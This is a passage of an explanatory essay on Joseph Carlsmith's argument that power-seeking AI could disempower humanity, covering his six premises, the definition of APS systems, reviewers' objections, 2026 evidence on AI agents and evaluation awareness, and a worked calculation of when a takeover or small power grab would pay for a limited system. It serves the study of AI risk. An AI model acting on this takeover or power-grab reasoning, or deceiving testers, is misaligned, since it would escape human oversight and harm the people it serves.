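# Power-seeking AI risk without superintelligence: the capability threshold and the step to human disempowerment

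## The six premises and how their probabilities multiply

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. One version of the worry is that an AI system with the wrong goals might gather money, computing capacity and influence, which help with almost any goal, and that people might then be unable to take them back. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks this worry into six premises, assigns each a probability and multiplies them. The result was about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

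Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. His team there, Worldview Investigations, examined the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes, especially those about advanced AI. Carlsmith recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that one early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and the work on power-seeking belonged under "AI bad". The team wanted thoughtful readers who distrusted Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or identify the mistake. A list of premises that assigns a probability to each suits that aim, because it gives critics specific claims to dispute. The report presents Carlsmith's own views, not Open Philanthropy's. He now works at the AI company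 Anthropic on the constitution for its Claude models, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

Earlier accounts of AI catastrophe often began with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses the improvement to improve itself further. Before long, a single system dominates the world. Carlsmith's argument relies on neither recursive self-improvement nor a single dominant system. It concerns humans as a whole losing out, whether to one system or to many. Carlsmith thinks a world closer to the earlier accounts would be more dangerous, but he said in *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, a talk from March 2022, that the danger is still very real for people who don't believe those accounts. His argument also doesn't assume that AI agents maximise a mathematical utility function, an assumption that critics of the earlier accounts had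 often attacked.

### Power-seeking and alignment

A planning AI system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide, copy itself or fight back, because it won't reach the goal if people switch it off. It may also be better at this than the people trying to stop it. A nuclear meltdown does terrible harm, and the contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist the cleanup. A crashed plane, in Carlsmith's comparison, just sits there. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to the AI case because they are good at copying themselves, but they can't work out what their opponents will do next.

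Carlsmith narrows the question to power because a faulty AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist removal. He finds it hard to see how people would fail to contain such a fault before it reached an existential scale. This contrast explains why a power-seeking system would be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build one. The premises address that question.

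In these premises, misaligned behaviour is behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from the system's objectives rather than from a lack of skill. An employee who steals money from the company may be highly competent but is doing something the company doesn't want, unlike an employee who tries to give a good presentation and fails. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour aimed at gaining or keeping power. Stealing money is an everyday example, since money is a simple form of power.

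Much misaligned behavior does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system running an electrical grid that, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies town A but leaves town B without electricity during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system has not sought power. It would be engaging in misaligned power-seeking if it hacked into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries to town A, or resisted engineers who came to remove it from the grid.

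A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. Full PS-alignment is stricter and requires that the system would not do so on any physically possible input. Practical PS-alignment requires much less than good character. Suppose a firm hires Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. The firm pays him, keeps him away from its bank account and relies on the law to deter theft. Bob does the job and steals nothing, though he might steal in some situation he never encounters. His good behavior depends on his abilities as well as his wishes. If he became a good enough hacker, the firm's precautions could fail without the firm noticing.

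### The premises and their product

Carlsmith's premises are about APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make plans and understand what power would do for them. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Claim | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
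|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
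| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking scales until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every percentage below the top row is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a claim is true supposing that the claims above it are true. The rule for combining two claims is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

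If there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and an 80% chance that the match is off should it rain, then the chance of rain and a cancelled match together is 40%. The 80% tells you nothing about dry days. Six claims work the same way:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%

Under these probabilities, APS systems would become feasible in 650 of 1,000 possible futures, and in 520 of those people would also have strong reasons to build them. In 208 of those 520, aligned systems would be harder to build than misaligned ones. About 135 of the 208 would lead to trillion-dollar failures, 54 to permanent disempowerment and 51 to existential catastrophe.

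The rule doesn't require the premises to be independent of one another, and they clearly aren't. The 65% for High-impact failures applies only to futures in which APS systems are feasible, the incentives to use them are strong, and safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are tempting to use. Anyone substituting their own numbers has to estimate the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true. People find this difficult, and critics dispute whether long chains of premises push the total too low.

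Carlsmith argues for some of these probabilities in much more depth than others. The figure for Timelines is his own forecast, drawing on other Open Philanthropy research, and he barely argues for it. For Incentives, his main argument is usefulness, since running a company or a scientific programme takes planning and some grasp of who holds power. He also counts indirect incentives. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. Planning and strategic awareness might likewise be side effects of the cheapest method of training. The remaining 20% covers the chance that collections of specialised systems do these tasks without forming an APS system.

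The alignment difficulty premise says that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to release. It could be false even if safe systems were very hard to build, provided that unsafe ones rarely looked good enough to release. Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult. He was much less sure that practical PS-alignment would be, because people can limit what a system can do and what situations it encounters, as the firm did with Bob. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless the system deceived its testers, and thought that regulation and liability would make companies hesitate. For these reasons, he gave the premise a probability of 40%.

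The argument could be divided into different premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses closely related claims, but includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. It also treats acquiring misaligned goals and seeking power to achieve them as two steps.

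On the "High-impact failures" premise, Carlsmith reasoned that if the earlier premises hold, the less responsible actors will start using risky systems, and others will feel pressure to follow so they don't fall behind. But he also reasoned that smaller failures would probably have given warning by then, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

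### From damage to lost control

The premises so far require nothing worse than a very expensive disaster. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The country continued to govern itself despite that loss. The Disempowerment premise adds loss of control. It requires the power-seeking to add up, across however many systems are involved, until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.

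He gave this step 40%. He wrote that a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the end of human control, and that there is no guarantee that one leads to the other, especially if AI advances slowly. But a world that had allowed that much damage would already be in a dire state. The 40% is therefore an uncalculated judgement about how well people would respond under pressure.

Multiplying the first five rows gives a 5.4% probability of permanent disempowerment, regardless of how bad that would be. The probability of trillion-dollar failures is 13.5%, so the remaining 8.1 percentage points or so cover futures in which AI systems seek power and do trillion-dollar damage, but humans avoid permanent disempowerment. If Disempowerment is changed to 10% and every other figure stays the same, the probability of existential catastrophe is 1.3%. If it is changed to 80%, the probability is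 10.3%.

The Catastrophe premise is that the loss would count as existential. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilisation could realistically develop. Such an event need not kill anyone. Similarly, a family that irrevocably signs away its house, its savings and all its future earnings loses most of what it could have become, even if every member is alive and well.

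Someone could accept that humans will be disempowered but deny that this would be a catastrophe if they expect the AI systems to build a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to agree on what is right. Carlsmith doesn't find this a good reason for optimism. A program designed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right if people choose it knowingly, but his premise concerns a loss of power that is forced on them. In his talk he remarked that this question is rarely the crux, and multiplying by this premise lowers the estimate only from 5.4% to 5.1%.

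### How far to trust the numbers

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". His central figure varied between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Given that range, the decimal places in the table are there only to make the multiplication easy to follow.

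The premises are also loosely worded, and Carlsmith did not think them precise enough for a prediction market. They leave open how strong a "strong" incentive is and how much harder "much harder" is, so two people who argue about a premise may have different claims in mind. He considered the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous than the individual premises. He gave numbers despite the imprecision because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it hard for people to find out where they disagree.

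He also had two doubts that did not concern any single premise. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. The people he talked to most about the subject were also friends and colleagues who were already worried about it, and he expected that this had influenced his thinking in ways he could not fully correct.

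One reason to raise the figure is that a catastrophe of this sort could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too. The Alignment Newsletter (2021), a weekly digest of research in the field, described the 5% as a lower bound for this reason. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to cover such cases. Even then, the estimate would exclude people who use AI to seize power for themselves, AI catastrophes that involve no power-seeking, and everything after 2070.

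## What counts as a dangerous system

An AI system counts as an APS system if it has what Carlsmith calls advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability makes a system's power-seeking worth worrying about, while planning and awareness could give it a reason to seek power.

### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, politics or war. Generality isn't strictly part of the definition, as Carlsmith pointed out to a reviewer, Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. A system that could break into almost any computer but couldn't design a bridge might therefore qualify. A chess program doesn't qualify, because beating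 every human at chess brings very little power.

Many smaller systems can count as a single system if together they come close to fully automating the task. A drug company already divides work among people this way. Chemists propose molecules, other staff run the trials, lawyers deal with regulators, and none of them could produce a drug alone. An AI version might use a separate model for each job, and under Carlsmith's definition we would compare the whole collection with the best humans.

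Other writers on AI risk set the bar elsewhere:

| Threshold | What it requires | How it differs from advanced capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | In the sense Carlsmith prefers, unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers | Covers nearly all tasks, including those that bring no power |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Often some version of human-level AI, sometimes a human-like ability to learn | May concern what a system can learn, not what it can already do |
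| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest | Requires far more breadth and a wider margin |
| Transformative AI | AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Concerns effects on the world, not abilities |

These thresholds can't be ranked from lowest to highest. A system that can do whatever an average person can do, which is one meaning of "human-level AI", might not beat the best humans at anything. It would then fail Carlsmith's test, while a narrow system with extraordinary hacking skill could pass. Carlsmith avoids the term "transformative AI" because disempowering humanity would itself be a transformation on that scale. A forecast of disempowerment shouldn't start by assuming such a transformation.

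He admits that his own bar is low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He describes it as closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and doubts that any capability threshold is both. If he needed a more precise threshold, he would choose the version of human-level AI in the table, in which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He doesn't use it because he thinks the danger could arise before machines reach that level.

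The low bar has a cost. It makes the Timelines premise easier to satisfy, so the later premises have to separate the dangerous systems from the fairly harmless ones. Carlsmith's last five probabilities multiply to about 7.9%, and his estimate is therefore 65% × 7.9%, or 5.1%. But the 7.9% is an average over very different futures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that machines reach the stricter bar in 35 out of 100 futures and that catastrophe follows in 14% of those. Suppose that in another 30 futures they clear only Carlsmith's bar, and that catastrophe follows in 1% of those. Then:

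(35 × 14%) + (30 × 1%) = 4.9 + 0.3 = 5.2 catastrophes per 100 futures

Someone who considered only the stronger systems when judging the later premises would apply the 14% to all 65 futures and get 9.1%. The definition of an APS system can change the total a lot if people forget how weak some of these systems are.

The low bar also fits poorly with the picture Carlsmith sketches before his premises, in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and building agents "much more intelligent than humans" is playing with fire. By intelligence he means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and explaining. Some writers support the picture by pointing to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never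 controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees concerns an agent that is better at nearly everything. Humans don't dominate chimpanzees through one outstanding skill, so the comparison doesn't fit a system that is superb at hacking but mediocre elsewhere. Carlsmith concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that the background picture may require fuller automation of human cognitive abilities than his capability test implies. He adds that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, and that it's debatable how much human dominance comes from intelligence rather than from culture, technology and trade.

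The six premises are still consistent, because the probability assigned to each can allow for the weaker systems. But the background picture's comparison with chimpanzees gives a reason to fear broadly superior agents, and that reason gets weaker as a system gets closer to the capability threshold. The argument needs a separate account of how a system that only just meets the threshold would turn skill at a few tasks into power over people who are still better at others.

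### Planning and strategic awareness

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith models it on ordinary human activities, such as planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. The planner predicts what its possible actions would lead to and picks those whose results do best by its own criteria. For Carlsmith, a system counts, whatever its algorithm, if it does something close enough to this that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove seems more like a reflex than a plan, but he grants that the line blurs quickly because all complex thought consists of many simple steps.

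Strategic awareness requires the planner's models to represent fairly accurately what gaining or keeping power would bring about. Carlsmith suggests two questions that a strategically aware system could answer about as well as a human: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it makes plans. In 2021 he applied these two tests to several systems, with the following results.

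| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It does nothing close to planning with a model of the world | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Yes | No. Its models stop at the edge of the board |
| MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it | Yes | No, by the same reasoning |
| Self-driving cars | Yes, for various cars, as far as he understood them | Probably not. Their models cover routes and nearby traffic |
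| GPT-3, a text-prediction model from 2020 | Unclear | Only if it had suitable models and planned with them |

The planning test rules out little. AlphaGo passes it because it plans very well, but it models only a Go board and its stones, and nobody worries that it will seize power. A self-driving car models somewhat more of the world, but not what would follow if it controlled the car company.

Readers of GPT-3's text couldn't tell whether the model did something like planning internally while it chose words. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that it represented their long-term consequences. A language model that writes an excellent business plan at someone's request doesn't count as a planner for that alone. It would have to use plans to choose its own outputs in pursuit of its own objectives.

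Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a system to maximise utility or contain an explicit mathematical objective. The system's goals needn't be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. It needn't plan all the time, rewrite itself or keep learning after training. It can be made up of parts that don't plan individually. A system that only answers questions counts if it plans its answers in pursuit of some objective. A system that has an objective only while it works on an assigned task also counts.

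A definition this broad covers many possible designs, but it leaves more to prove later. An agent with goals only for the next twenty minutes counts as a planner just as much as one with plans for the next century, but it may have little use for power that takes years to build.

### Disputes over the definition

Several outside reviewers of a draft of Carlsmith's report, including an anonymous academic computer scientist, were uneasy about its definition of an APS system. Open Philanthropy had asked for the reviews, and Carlsmith published the ones he had permission to share, some with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

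Aschenbrenner thought that much of what matters, perhaps most of it, was strategic awareness. He took this to involve long-range planning, though he found the line between the two a bit fuzzy. He considered such planning much harder to build than a language model of human ability. A system would need it to deceive people for long, because it would have to look harmless through extensive testing and then extensive real-world use, until it had enough power to stop pretending. Aschenbrenner put the chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070 at 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. He expected other very capable AI to come first and to give people tools and experience.

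Carlsmith agreed that the planning would probably have to be quite sophisticated, and that a human-level language model wouldn't automatically be capable of it. But he was forecasting something more advanced, and he had more than deception in mind. He answered the objection that the line between planning and awareness is fuzzy by defining planning as the use of a model to pursue objectives, and awareness as the sophistication of that model. This distinction fits AlphaGo well, since it plans expertly with a very narrow model. But it doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner's concern, because the definition sets no minimum length for a plan. A system that thinks ten minutes ahead could meet the definition and still be unable to carry out a deception that takes years.

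The philosopher David Thorstad wanted to know how broad strategic awareness has to be, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wanted more clarity about what it is. Carlsmith's definition requires a system's models to be broad enough to cover different forms of power over humans and the real world. He also says awareness comes in degrees and gives no cut-off. An AI agent that runs an investment fund might understand exactly what more money would do for it but have no useful model of courts, armies or its own off switch. Someone who counts this agent as strategically aware should think APS systems are more likely to appear, but that a typical one is less likely to disempower anybody.

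Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave the most detailed criticism of the definition in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He thought "APS system" was a large improvement on terms like "AGI", but a little inelegant. He proposed a shorter definition, under which an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. This would combine capability and awareness into one condition. It also makes it easy to state the problem facing developers, who may have to build systems that can figure out how to seize power but choose not to.

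Carlsmith liked that way of stating the problem but had two reservations about the shorter definition. He had tied capability to today's world so that a system would still count as APS if it arrived when everyone had better defences. A hacking system that could have robbed any bank in 2021 might fail in 2040, but he still wanted it to count. The shorter definition would also include systems that can plan how to seize power but don't use their planning to pursue objectives, and he wanted to exclude those.

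Garfinkel's second concern was modularity, the degree to which a system consists of separate parts. Groups, rather than individuals, perform most of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station with the help of much software, and an AI system that "fully automates engineering" might also be spread across many models. Garfinkel suspected that this matters a lot. Comparisons with institutions would become more useful, and comparisons with human psychology or evolution less so. Problems might come mainly from how people connect the models, rather than from how they train each one. Keeping humans in the loop might also work better against a network of parts than against a single power-seeking mind. He suggested that Carlsmith could exclude loose networks of thousands of distinct models from the definition or treat them as a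 secondary case.

Carlsmith granted much of this. He wrote that Google is an agent of a kind, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very large human will often go wrong. He kept modular systems in the definition because he didn't want readers to conclude that modularity removes the danger. If developers can't write the basic skills by hand and have to train models to perform them, much of the useful thinking will happen inside the modules, where it's hard to inspect. People could then face an institution that is hard to understand both as a whole and in its parts. Both men were more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking emerges only from the interaction of many systems, so the objection is relevant to how dangerous an APS system would be, even if it doesn't settle which systems count as APS.

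They disagreed more deeply about planning. Garfinkel pointed out that a chess program can learn to protect its queen just by playing enough games, without ever looking ahead. He argued that, in principle, enough experience can produce any behaviour that planning can. He still singled out planning, partly because it makes systems more capable when relevant experience is scarce, and partly because it hides dangerous changes. A villain who had to learn world domination by trial and error would alarm everyone long before he succeeded, but one who could work it all out in his head might not.

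Carlsmith thinks planning matters because it can lead a system to seek power. A system that models the effects of its actions can predict that more power would help it, and can act on that even if no earlier version of it sought power. A system that only learned habits from experience could also develop power-seeking habits, but he finds that version of the argument weaker.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith also meant different things by "planning". In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel compared AlphaGo with and without its search procedure, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. More time improves the moves AlphaGo finds by search, but the network alone plays whatever move its training favours, however long it has. Garfinkel would call only the searching version a planner in the strict sense, and he doubted that a network with eight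 layers could do anything comparable in a single pass. Carlsmith counts any system whose output depends in the right way on something like a simulation of what would happen, including one inside the network. He accepted that shallow networks probably couldn't do much of this, and that planning in Garfinkel's sense carries an extra danger, because a system that improves by planning can change its behaviour without new data.

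Garfinkel also distrusted the word "objectives", because it makes readers imagine single-minded agents. His counterexample was the couch potato, a person who plays video games at home, runs a few errands and considers going to the gym but decides to stay in. Couch potatoes plan and understand what money and power are, yet they don't try to take over anything, and it seems that slightly changing their goals wouldn't make them try. Carlsmith agreed that a couch potato is a strategically aware planner. He replied that most couch potatoes would still do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so even they seek power when it takes little enough effort, and that the hard part is to build a system that is equally unthreatening but better than humans at science, hacking or military strategy. But he conceded that many excellent scientists and engineers resemble couch potatoes in the relevant way,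 which suggests that great skill needn't come with a strong desire for power.

### AI agents in late 2026

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That no longer describes the leading systems well.

AI agents clearly pass the planning test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers increasingly deploy AI systems as agents that work through long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. People commonly supervise such an agent with another AI system, which reads its actions and the text in which it reasons about what to do next. An agent that reasons in text and then acts is similar to Carlsmith's traveller, who books a flight and then catches it. Agents also fit Garfinkel's stricter sense of planning better than GPT-3 did, because they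 can keep reasoning before they commit to an action. This evidence doesn't show that agents have lasting goals, but the definition doesn't require them. It doesn't require obedience either, so agents can meet it despite the recent incidents AISI mentions, including one in its own testing, in which they did not behave as intended.

Advanced capability is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how finely one divides the tasks. The strongest case that AI has reached it is in research mathematics. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026), the head of the AI safety company Apollo Research, cites an unreleased OpenAI model that had produced a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which human mathematicians had failed to determine for decades.

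If proving very hard theorems is a task in its own right, AI has outperformed the best humans at it. But Carlsmith also requires that the tasks bring significant power, and proving a theorem about fluids brings little besides fame. Scientific research as a whole does bring power, but it includes choosing which questions to pursue and recognising which results matter, which AI systems have not fully automated.

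Evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is mixed. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

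That is a long way from GPT-3, but the measure doesn't settle the question, for three reasons. The people in the comparison were skilled, but not necessarily the best in the world. A model that fails half the time has not fully automated a task. And 27 hours is about three and a half working days, whereas a serious research project can take a year. If the trend held, models would need about six more doublings, or a little under two years, to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

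Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for whether a research direction is promising. A system with these strengths and weaknesses could be superhuman at many parts of research and still depend on people to tell it what is worth doing.

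AI research is a useful test case, because skill at it could bring a good deal of power and the leading companies automate it as far as they can. Hobbhahn reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. Given the task of speeding up code that trains a small model, Claude made it 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

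Those estimates deserve some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. It also discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Even if the estimates are right, people still lead most of the work at Anthropic.

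Forecasters who expect very fast progress agree that AI has not yet replaced these researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without any AI. This is close to Carlsmith's test applied to AI research. Whether AI agents already pass the capability test is therefore disputed. They pass if a part of research, such as theorem-proving, can count as a power-granting task, but fail if the task has to be a whole field of work. There is much less dispute about Carlsmith's stricter bar, which requires machines to do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. They can't yet do that, even inside Anthropic.

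AI agents clearly meet part of the requirement for strategic awareness, but people can reasonably dispute whether they meet the rest. Current models can discuss at length what more computing power would do for an AI system, or what might happen if one resisted shutdown. They also seem to recognise their own situation, which AlphaGo had no way to represent. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

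A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily understand power or plan with that understanding. Carlsmith's definition requires a system to use its knowledge of power in choosing what to do, and a model that writes a good essay about shutdown hasn't necessarily done that. Tests are the obvious way to find out, but a model that suspects a test might behave better than it would elsewhere. The awareness that helps a system qualify as APS therefore also makes it harder for people to learn what the system would do with power.

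## Whether misaligned systems would aim at large-scale power

A system can understand power perfectly well and still leave it alone. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to go after power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, since it helps with most goals. The idea has weak and strong versions, and it is easy to argue for a weak one and then rely on a strong one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

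| Claim | What it means | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization (weak) | Power would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals | More money would help you do most of what you want to do |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to try to get some power | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (strong) | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people try to rule the world |

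Each claim is much harder to establish than the one above it. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

### The claim in Carlsmith's report

In 2021, Carlsmith argued for a version of Goal Pursuit. Suppose an APS system sometimes misbehaves because it is planning towards objectives its designers didn't intend. He claimed that, by default, we should then expect it to seek power in unintended ways too, on at least some physically possible inputs. Power is useful almost by definition, and a planner that understands power can notice this. An agent with more options is also more likely to have a good one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already listed several things that would help with most goals, including staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better and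 acquiring resources.

Carlsmith's example of an AI system learning that resources are useful is a hide-and-seek experiment by OpenAI. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents in a world with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and then to lock away the ramps that the seekers were using to climb over the barricades. But OpenAI hadn't tried to discourage the agents from controlling objects, and Carlsmith wasn't sure how much planning they did.

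Carlsmith's conclusion is weak, because it covers any amount of unintended power-seeking, even on inputs that the system may never receive. A system that would copy itself to a second server if it found the password would qualify. So would a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions, an example he took from Garfinkel. He also treated the conclusion as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce systems that never consider plans for seizing power, although they would have to keep overlooking useful plans that they were well placed to see.

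The Disempowerment premise requires far more than this, though less than Thorstad's strong claim. It concerns the combined effect of all the systems involved, which could disempower humanity even if each system aimed only at its own narrower goals. In his replies to Garfinkel in the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith gave a good deal of weight to a similar future, in which misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within about five years, without a coordinated rebellion.

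Someone who argues that AI systems could disempower humans through many small grabs for power has to explain why so many systems would grab power at around the same time, but doesn't have to show that any of them wants to rule the world.

### Why failure matters more to a weaker system

A limited system is more likely to fail if it tries to take over, so it has to give more weight to what failure would cost. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a system values continued cooperation with humans at 0.6, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth:

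p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The attempt pays only if p is above 60%. More generally, if cooperation is worth C, success S and failure F, it pays when:

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

A superintelligence with a 99% chance of success would try to take power even if it valued cooperation at 0.98. To predict what a system this strong will do, it is almost enough to know that it values success more than cooperation, which is roughly the weak claim. A system with a 10% chance would try only if it valued cooperation at less than 0.1, so to predict what it will do, we need to know how much it values each outcome.

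The break-even point moves a lot when the values change:

| Illustrative case | Cooperation | Success | Failure | An attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Takeover, with a worse penalty for failure | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 80% |
| Takeover by a system that gets little from cooperation | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| A small grab, such as some unauthorised computing time | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 20% |

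A system that would be foolish to attempt a takeover might still gain from seizing a small amount of power, because it has little to lose if someone catches it. This makes small power grabs by limited systems more plausible than bids for world domination.

In 2021, Carlsmith discussed whether power would be worth the effort of seeking it. He wrote that most people won't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. For a system that only just meets his capability threshold, disempowering humanity would be much more like starting the company than picking up the cheque.

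### Thorstad's objections to counting goals

Thorstad first made this criticism in 2023, in "Exaggerating the risks", a series of posts on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He wrote that almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, would be better placed to achieve its goals if it had more power, but that it doesn't follow that toads are disposed to disempower humanity. He complained that Carlsmith had argued mainly for the first, nearly trivial claim and had given no argument that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower everyone. This is a little unfair, since Carlsmith's conclusion was about what systems would do, not only about what would help them. But Thorstad was right that Carlsmith hadn't argued for the step from seeking some power to seeking that much.

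Other researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. Thorstad (2024) examines two of these attempts in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In one, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent agent that divides resources among regions of the universe. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. This is bad for humans only if the agent cares little about what happens where they live, which is the point in dispute.

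Alexander Turner and colleagues imagined an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They defined the power of a state s as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

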